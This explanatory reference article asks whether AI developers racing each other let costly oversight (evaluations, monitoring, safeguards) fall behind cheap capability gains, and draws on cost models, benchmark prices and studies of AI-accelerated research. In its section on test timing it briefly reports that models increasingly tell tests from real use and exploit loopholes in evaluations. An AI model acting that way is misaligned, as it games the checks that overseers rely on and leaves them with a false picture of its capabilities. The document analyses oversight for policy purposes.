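# Whether costly oversight can keep pace with cheap capability gains when AI developers compete

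## The argument and the terms it uses

Oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is everything people do to learn what the system can and will do and to keep it within limits. Developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of a system's abilities or behaviour. They also monitor systems in use, open them to auditors and build safeguards that block dangerous requests. This work takes money, staff and computing power that a developer could use to make its next system more capable. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete to build the most capable systems. The question is whether that competition leads them to let oversight fall behind.

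In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gave a nearly complete version of the argument that oversight falls behind when developers compete. They reasoned that responsible development costs time and money, that being first to market is often profitable, and that companies spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders. Anthropic's chief executive made a similar case in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), warning that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". He called for pacing, or slowing capability development so that safety work can catch up.

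The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. One step up in capability costs a developer less than the oversight that matches it.
2. A developer that skips oversight gets ahead of one that pays for it.
3. Much of the harm from an unsafe system falls on people outside the company that built it.
4. No rule makes every rival pay for oversight.

Therefore, competing developers let oversight fall behind capability.

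### Costs, harms and rules

A capability gain is an increase in what a system can do. It can come from more training, better methods, added tools or more computation when the system runs. The frontier is the capability level of the most capable systems at a given date.

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) takes the term from the researcher Paul Christiano and defines it more narrowly, as the marginal cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the tax as added computation and time that slow development.

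The safety tax is a total, but the claim about capability steps requires comparing two costs. The oversight cost ratio is the cost of the extra oversight needed to hold risk constant after one capability step, divided by the cost of that step. A ratio above 1 means that the oversight costs more than the step. The term is this reference's own shorthand, not an established measure.

The argument assumes that skipping oversight puts a developer ahead and that being ahead is worth something. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers sometimes do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and enter a market whose rules and customers they understand. They say their analysis covers the more pessimistic cases, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. The race doesn't need an end point, because a company that only wants to stay ahead has the same reason to hurry,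 especially when its rivals are close.

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a defendant's risk before trial, where bias is more likely to hurt the accused than the court that bought the software. A company can also lose no more than it owns, so if a very large disaster causes more damage than that, even strict liability leaves part of the cost with the victims. The company therefore has reason to give the worst outcomes too little weight.

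In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk-management initiatives were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. California, for instance, sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting. In September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that the accord carries no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. Developers therefore face some duties, but none is a common rule (a limit or duty that binds every competitor at once) on how much oversight must accompany each capability gain.

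### Two developers with the same budget

Suppose two developers each have a budget of 100. A capability step costs 10 and the oversight that matches it costs 15, so the oversight cost ratio is 1.5. The careful developer pays for both, at 25 per step, and completes 4 steps, while the careless one skips oversight and completes 10.

If better tools cut the price of oversight to 5, the careful developer pays 15 a step and completes 6.7 steps, while its rival still completes 10. The gap narrows from 6 steps to 3.3 but does not close.

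| Oversight cost per step | Oversight cost ratio | Steps, careful developer | Steps, careless developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 10 |

If the ratio of oversight cost to capability cost is *k*, the careful developer completes 1/(1 + *k*) as many steps as the careless one. This fraction reaches 1 only when oversight is free. When the two costs are equal, the careful developer still completes half as many steps, so a ratio of 1 is not a threshold.

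If both developers keep oversight, they tie at 4 steps, and either could take a six-step lead by dropping it alone. If both drop it, they tie at 10 steps each, and all 20 steps are unchecked. A developer that then returned to oversight alone would fall six steps behind. When each developer cares more about the lead than about the harm it would itself suffer, dropping oversight is an equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone.

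In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too. If the rival is holding back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of your own extinction, and winning may not be worth that. Both countries rushing can therefore be an equilibrium, and so can both holding back. Restraint can be an equilibrium here because the disaster would also strike the country that rushes, so the conclusion that oversight falls behind depends heavily on who bears the harm.

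### Why the cost difference proves nothing alone

To extend the budget example, suppose each unchecked step brings an expected harm of 40, in the same units, and that oversight removes the harm entirely. A developer that bears all of the harm faces a full cost of 50 for an unchecked step (10 for the step and 40 for the harm) and 25 for a checked one (10 for the step and 15 for oversight). It therefore buys the oversight, even though oversight costs 50% more than the step itself.

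If the developer bears only a tenth of the harm, it no longer checks, because an unchecked step costs it 14 and a checked one still costs 25. Lowering the price of oversight to that of capability doesn't change the decision, since a checked step then costs 20. Even if oversight costs only 5, a checked step costs 15, which is still 1 more than an unchecked one. But if oversight stays at 15 and customers pay 12 more for a checked step, the net cost of that step drops to 13 and the developer checks.

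A developer buys oversight when its price is lower than the harm the developer itself would bear plus whatever customers pay for safety. A race makes this condition harder to meet, because 15 units of oversight also reduce the developer's lead by a step and a half. The oversight cost ratio affects how strong the incentive to skimp is, and the other three premises determine whether the developer does skimp.

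Askell and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why drug makers, who also profit from speed, do not cut safety work. Regulation, liability and market pressure have made them bear more of the cost of failure. In some markets, much of this pressure comes from buyers. Few people would buy a fast but unsafe self-driving car, and Jensen and colleagues conclude that the safety tax in such a market may be small or absent. But this works only if buyers can judge safety, and Askell and colleagues expect most buyers of advanced AI to know little about the harm a system might do.

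The effect of competition on safety research also depends on the kind of harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition can lead companies to spend too much on safety research as well as too little, and that it should prompt considerable investment in research on many types of accident. According to the paper, the leading companies neglect research into rare catastrophes. This claim is much narrower than saying they neglect safety in general, and it is more plausible, because companies lose customers when a chatbot fails every day but have not yet lost anything from a disaster that has never happened.

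Amodei hopes that rivalry will lead companies to compete on safety in a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he reports that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the effect is usually good, but he suspects that some candidates cite the practice because they want to fit in, and he considers Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate" as the goal of such a race. Amodei's evidence is an executive's recollection of recruiting. It shows that reputation has some value to rivals, but not whether that value is enough to pay for oversight. Amodei also proposes principles for legislation in his essay, so he does not rely on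 the market alone.

### What it means to keep pace

People who say that oversight should keep pace with capability can mean at least three things, and a developer can succeed at one while failing at another.

One meaning is a constant spending share: oversight receives the same fraction of the budget as capability spending grows. An outsider with access to the accounts could check this, which is its main attraction. But a constant share holds risk steady only if safety does not become harder to achieve as systems improve. Jensen and colleagues write the relation as

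*s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^α · *p*^(−θ) and *p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^β

Here *s* is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, *p* is the performance of its system, and *X*ₛ and *X*ₚ are the computation it devotes to safety and to performance. *A* and *B* are constants. The exponents α and β describe how effective each use of computation is, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

If α and β are both one half, doubling performance takes four times the computation. A developer that quadruples its spending on both safety and performance keeps the share going to each constant. If θ is 1, its odds of avoiding disaster also stay constant. If θ is 2, they halve. Odds of 9 to 1, for example, become 4.5 to 1, which lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 90 percent to about 82 percent. To keep the original odds in that case, the developer would have to multiply its safety computation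 by sixteen. The value of θ is an assumption here, though Jensen and colleagues think a substantial trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely.

Constant risk is the more demanding standard, and the oversight cost ratio is based on it. Under this standard, the chance of serious harm should not rise as capability increases, whatever it costs to prevent that. Risk is also far harder to observe than spending, especially the risk of an unprecedented disaster.

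Others use "keep pace" to mean that the tests that could reveal a danger are finished before release. Doubling the testing budget will not achieve this if a good test still takes six months to build and a new model comes out every three months. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Tests finished on time can also be inconclusive. In 2025 several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, and whether the risk stayed constant depended on how well those safeguards worked.

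### The safety range and the capability frontier

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The paper uses a simple picture by Carlsmith that connects timing with risk. Each developer has a capability frontier, which is the most capable system it has developed or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most capable system it can develop or deploy safely. ("The frontier" without qualification means that of the whole field.) Development is safe as long as the developer's capability frontier stays inside its safety range.

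Three things help keep the frontier within the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation tracks where the range and the frontier lie, and capability restraint is the ability to stop before the frontier leaves the range. Carlsmith's essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where toxic slime covers parts of the floor. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

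Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw two conclusions about racing. The first is that risk evaluation loses much of its value when a developer cannot stop, because learning that a system is unsafe achieves little if the developer will release it anyway. Spending on tests therefore improves safety only if the developer is also willing to wait. The second is that racing shortens the time available for research at each level of capability. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it, and the safety range will probably have moved less by the time the frontier reaches it.

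Carlsmith calls this a toy model and notes that it leaves out several complications, including that capability has many dimensions, safety is a matter of degree, and the risks that different developers create can interact. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a similar gap mathematically by measuring how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold. The most important complication for the argument about competition is that every developer has its own frontier and range. A cautious company can stay well inside its range while a rival leaves its own. Carlsmith adds that fear of losing power or market advantage to each other gives both companies a reason to take greater risks.

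## Why capability gains can be cheap

A developer can build a more capable system without training a larger one from scratch. It can improve a model it already has, use better training methods, learn from a rival that has already made the same advance, or use its existing AI systems for the research. Any of these can make a capability gain cost much less than the model it builds on, which raises the oversight cost ratio unless oversight gets cheaper too.

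### Improving a model that already exists

Pre-training is the long, expensive first run in which a language model learns from massive amounts of data. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews post-training enhancements, which developers can add afterwards, and sorts them into five kinds.

Tool enhancements teach a model to use a calculator, a search engine or a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives, for example by asking it to reason step by step. Scaffolding is a program around the model that splits a task into parts, stores intermediate results and passes work between copies of the model. Solution choice means generating many candidate answers and submitting the best one. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and its attempts are independent, 100 attempts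 will almost certainly include a correct answer, so with a good judge to pick it out, the model can solve such problems regularly. Data enhancements improve the examples used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset. A model can write some of these examples itself.

Davidson and colleagues converted test-score improvements into a compute-equivalent gain, because five extra points on a mathematics test are not comparable to five on a coding test. Suppose a model trained with computation *C* scores *p*, and an enhancement raises its score to *p*\*. If reaching *p*\* without the enhancement would have taken training computation *C′*, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

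Their estimate for Toolformer is an example. Toolformer is a fairly small language model that was fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. Training the original model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and the fine-tuning added about 10¹⁹, or roughly 0.1 percent. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, about 20 times as many. Because Toolformer beat GPT-3 rather than matching it, the gain on those tests is more than 20. The tools did not significantly improve translation, so the gain there is about 1.

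| Kind of enhancement | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times |
| Solution choice | A second model rates 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
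| Data | A small model learns from a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of what the original training cost. They cite an estimate that the computation used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. One percent of that is $500,000, which many organisations could afford. However, several of the largest gains shift some of the cost from training to use by making each answer many times more expensive. This matters far more to a company serving millions of users than to someone who wants to demonstrate an ability once.

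These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, did not count the cost of human labour, and say they lack high confidence in any single estimate. Toolformer and GPT-3 also come from different model families, so tools may not explain all of the difference between them. And a gain equivalent to 20 times the training on one kind of test is less valuable than actually doing 20 times the training, which would have improved the model at almost everything. The survey's broad finding is easier to trust than its individual numbers, since the same pattern appears across many unrelated techniques. This finding also means a model can become more dangerous after its developer has tested it, so Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start at a lower level of capability than the one known to be hazardous.

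The survey describes techniques from before 2024. Since then, the largest improvements have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, examined four measures of capability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by these models. Developers build reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and can take a lot of computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the benefit of 100 times more test-time compute (the computation a model uses while it works on a task). Epoch replies that this ratio rests on limited data and that the cost of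 reaching a given capability falls fast.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that the recent fast gains will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. If that is right, post-training is a cheap source of progress only while it remains a small part of the budget. The 2023 figure of under 1 percent still applies to outsiders improving a finished model, but it is a poor guide to what a leading company spends on its next one.

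### Better algorithms

Better training methods and better data let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They first combined 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that the score depends on training computation as follows:

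*C* = *k* · log *F* + *b*

Here *C* is the capability score and *F* is the computation used in training. The slope *k* measures how much extra computation raises the score, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

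At that rate, a training run that needs $100 million of computation today would need about $17 million in a year, at constant chip prices. But the estimates from the three model families that Ho and colleagues used range from a 1-fold to a 50-fold reduction per year, so the same run might still cost $100 million or as little as $2 million. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms at each date, whatever their overall capability, the central estimate was 9-fold, with a range from 3 to 40. The direction of the trend is much better established than its speed. All of these figures leave out the salaries and failed experiments that went into finding the better method, and count only the final training run.

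Leading developers usually use the saving to build more capable models rather than to spend less. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year on the same scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better algorithms would have delivered about 0.3 units a year with computation held fixed. On the central estimates, a little under half of progress at the frontier therefore came from using more computation.

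### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

The price of using a trained model has also fallen, which makes it cheaper for a developer to generate training data, run test-time compute or set AI agents to work on research. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens (fragments of words) each model processed by the lowest price on offer. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year.

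The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on a test of expert scientific knowledge, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On competition mathematics the factor was 11.7, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9. For software engineering it was 4.7, but that estimate used only 13 data points, and its interval of 0.7 to 32 is compatible with a rising price. Gundlach and colleagues then used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reduce the influence of changing profit margins. After also adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

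In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year, based on the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated a much slower decline using posted prices per token across the whole market, adjusted for capability. These fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 10 to 59 percent. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline came from buyers getting more capable models at similar prices. The capability-adjusted price did not fall between January and July 2026.

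The price of a completed task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. If the price per token falls by 40 percent but a newer model uses twice as many tokens, the task costs 20 percent more. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price per task had fallen. That result does not refute the larger estimates, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models in the main study of falling task costs. There is good evidence that someone who shops around can buy last year's performance for a fraction of last year's price, but much weaker evidence that the typical job has become cheaper.

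### Catching up with a leader

A follower can also save money by learning from the leader. The most direct method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The last row of the table above gives an early example, where the gain was about 10 for 2.5 percent of the original training cost. A follower can also read published research, or learn from a rival's product that something is possible and worth pursuing. If the leader releases its model's weights (the numbers that training produces), others can start from the finished model and pay nothing for its training.

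The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a rough measure of how quickly followers catch up. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had widened slightly from Epoch AI's earlier measurement of three months and 7 points.

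Other measurements suggest that the followers' lag may be longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, criticizes the usual comparisons for running every model in the same simple set-up rather than in the coding tools its developer trained it to use. The lag is also a poor measure of how far ahead the leader is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model already scored 60.

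Epoch AI's data also suggest how much computation a follower can save. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 after training that Epoch AI estimates at 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an updated version of its R1 model, which had taken 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighth as many. The models' index scores are almost the same, at 142.0 and 142.2, though each is uncertain by several points. This is only one pair of models, and it doesn't show that DeepSeek copied anything, because better algorithms of its own could explain the difference.

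### AI systems that do AI research

AI developers now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Code is only part of research, and more code is not necessarily better. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, argued from this figure that researchers have still become more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

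Workers' estimates of how much AI helps them vary widely. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants put the increase in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times and in their speed at 3 times. Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model later reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

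Over 11 weeks, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

The figures of 12 and 1.9 may both be right. Suppose AI makes half of the work in a research project 12 times faster, and the other half is waiting for experiments to run. The whole project then takes about 54 percent as long as before, a speed-up of only about 1.8 times. The employees' figures also come from informal polls and interviews, and may be too high.

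METR's estimate also has weaknesses. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR only tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster.

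Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which the company meets when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic said in a November 2026 stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recounts that estimates of the acceleration have been rising, from at least 1.5 in one Anthropic model's documentation to about 1.7 in another's. Still, the interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 extends well below 2, so a sustained doubling is plausible but not established.

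None of this shows that research now costs less. AI agents need chips and electricity, and a company that runs thousands of them may finish each step sooner but spend more on it. When developers are racing, the time saved may matter more than the cost, because faster steps leave less time to test each model, however much a developer can spend.

### The cost of staying in front

Companies with access to these savings are still spending more than ever. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending grows about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the capital spending of the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Much of that money pays for chips,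 data centres and power.

Using the most capable models has also become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. They explain that this can happen even as prices fall. If computation becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as much of it, that improvement costs 10 times more than the last one. On the science test, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

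In the earlier example, a developer completed ten capability steps for 100, or 10 each. If that developer were a leader whose budget grew fourfold in a year, as Anthropic's spending does, and its pace rose by METR's factor of 1.9, it would complete 19 steps for 400, or about 21 each. This estimate is crude because part of Anthropic's spending presumably goes to serving customers rather than research. But it suggests that a step at the frontier can become more expensive even while AI speeds up the work.

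Capability gains are therefore cheaper for followers than for leaders. If the leader spends 21 on a step and matching oversight costs 15, its oversight cost ratio is about 0.7. A follower that reaches the same level for an eighth of the spending pays about 2.6, so its ratio is about 5.7 if it has to repeat the oversight from scratch. It could lower that ratio by reusing the leader's tests and safeguards, and if its oversight also cost an eighth as much, the two ratios would be equal. But a follower can't copy everything cheaply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which would make it hard to overtake a leader by the same route.

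Leading developers can make some capability gains cheaply. Once a company has paid for a large model, it can add tools or better scaffolding for a small fraction of what the model cost, and each addition may call for new tests. Training the next model that sets a new frontier is expensive, but that expense could favour oversight, since a given testing bill is a smaller share of a larger budget.

Cheap gains by followers still put pressure on the leader because they limit how long an expensive lead lasts. Ho and colleagues found the ten most capable models within about 0.2 units of each other, or four to five months of progress at the rate they measured. A leader that holds back a finished model for four more months of testing could lose most of its advantage, even if the testing itself cost little.

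## What oversight costs and whether AI can lower the bill

The price of running a test is the easiest oversight cost to measure and, for a leading developer, one of the smallest. Building the test, timing human experts on the same tasks, finding out what a model can do at its best, and waiting for the results can each cost more. Published prices cover evaluations much better than monitoring or safeguards, so outsiders can't calculate the total cost.

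### Running tests and repeating them

Early tests of language models were mostly written questions. Many newer ones test agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, collects prices for both kinds of test. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that compares agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across 9 models and 9 benchmarks. That averages less than $2 a run, but testing one advanced model on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, cost as much as $2,829.

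Most of these prices cover a single attempt at each task, and an agent that solves a task once may fail it the next time. On the τ-bench benchmark, one agent's success rate fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when it had to succeed on all eight runs. Repeating every test eight times would raise the leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. Rare behaviour takes far more repeats to detect, and a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing something that happens once in 100 runs.

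Testers can save money by using only the most informative tasks, but this works much better for written questions than for agents.

| Kind of test | Example | Price of one evaluation | Largest saving that keeps models in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | HELM, 42 sets of questions | $85 to $10,926 | 100 to 200 times |
| Agent tasks | GAIA | $7.80 to $2,829 | 2 to 3.5 times |
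| Tasks in which the agent trains models | MLE-Bench, 75 competitions | About $5,500 | No general method |

These shortcuts preserve the ranking of models, which is enough for a leaderboard. But a safety decision often depends on whether a model has crossed a particular threshold, and a small sample that ranks models correctly may not show that. Some tests have no general shortcut, including those that measure whether AI can do AI research, an ability that developers watch closely.

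### How much computation a sound test needs

Every agent test needs a stopping rule, so testers usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use and count the task as failed if the agent reaches the cap. *More compute, more capability* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how much a cap can understate an agent's ability. AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents different token budgets and compared their scores. Agents solved about 8 percent of its short cybersecurity tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. One longer exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

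AISI also estimated time horizons. A model's 80 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14.

Longer tasks need more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the tester can't tell whether the agent lacked the ability or ran out of tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a cap that was adequate last year understates ability more this year and makes progress look slower than it is. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget.

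More computation doesn't always improve test scores. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, as in coding and mathematics. Once testers know where scores stop rising, they needn't pay for computation beyond that point, but finding it takes at least one expensive round of tests. AISI is trying to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs, which would reduce the cost of testing considerably if it works.

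Drawing out a model's full ability takes more than a token budget. Outsiders can add the tools, prompts and scaffolding that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, so a sound test has to try good versions of these too. On GAIA, for example, one agent scored 28.5 percent for $2,828 and another scored 57.6 percent for $1,686, so a tester who tried only the first would have paid more and underestimated what agents could do.

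Each of these requirements multiplies the cost of testing. The leaderboard paid about $500 on average to test one model on one benchmark. Using five different set-ups, eight repeats and a token budget 20 times as large would raise that to as much as $400,000, if every run used its whole budget. Twenty such benchmarks would cost up to $8 million, which Anthropic spends on computation and infrastructure in under two hours.

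The cost of running tests is therefore unlikely to limit oversight at the largest companies, but it is a serious obstacle for everyone else who might check their claims. A single evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500, and comparing six models with three runs each costs more than $150,000. Few university groups can pay that, which leaves the developers as the main source of evidence about their own systems.

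### When models outgrow the tests

A benchmark saturates when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them or show how capable they are. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, METR researcher Lawrence Chan said that benchmarks were saturating faster and faster. Models matched human performance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023. LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, came out in July 2024, and by September an OpenAI model was scoring 75 percent on its questions about fixing laboratory instructions, against about 79 percent for human experts.

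METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. This requires both tasks the model can do and tasks that are too hard for it. In May 2026, METR estimated a length of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. It has too few very long tasks and too few timings of people doing them.

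Timing people on a task is expensive because they have to do the task. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research engineering problems, uses 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to 8 hours. If experts cost $150 an hour, those attempts cost up to about $85,000. Running an AI agent through the same problems once costs between $140 and $840.

The bill grows as models become more capable. AISI estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months under its old token cap. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 94 hours in a year. Timing three experts on each of 20 tasks would cost $144,000 at 16 hours per attempt and $846,000 at 94 hours. Each 94-hour attempt would take an expert more than two working weeks. A company could hire more experts to run the attempts in parallel, but that wouldn't shorten any single attempt.

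Delay may be the most expensive part of oversight for a company in a race. Agents work faster than people on many tasks, but a test that follows an agent through five days of work still takes five days. If the developer finds a problem, it has to fix it and test again. With rivals only a few months behind, the $8 million test programme could cost far more in lost sales than in computation.

Saturation also changes what developers have to test. As long as a model fails at dangerous tasks, its developer can argue that it is not capable enough to do harm. Once the model succeeds, the developer has to show that safeguards would stop the harm. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI has determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its highest risk threshold, Critical, for cybersecurity. Developers can no longer use low test scores to justify releasing such a model, so they have to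 test its safeguards by paying skilled people to try to defeat them. Transformer describes this as slower and more expensive than running a benchmark.

### Testing before the price falls

The price of a fixed level of AI performance falls quickly, but the saving comes too late to help testers catch new abilities when they first appear. Ben Cottier explained why in a May 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Reasoning models do better the more computation they use, so a new ability first appears in expensive runs. The price of that ability then falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, by Cottier's figures. Testers who can afford only cheap tests will miss an ability that many people will soon be able to use.

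Suppose a new ability costs $1,000 per run, and a thorough test takes 300 runs, or $300,000. If the price falls ninefold in a year, a tester who waits a year pays about $33,000, but by then anyone can use the ability for $111 per run. Even at the slower decline that Gundlach and colleagues measured, a run would cost $100 to $200 after a year. Testing is most useful early, while developers and governments still have time to prepare, but that is also when it costs the most.

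Cottier estimated that thorough and timely evaluation would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. That is small for a leading developer, so his argument applies most strongly to public institutes and universities. It also implies an incentive problem, because the first developer to reach an ability pays the high price of testing it, while followers can read the results and prepare more cheaply. This benefit to followers is an externality that the first developer has no commercial reason to count when deciding how thoroughly to test.

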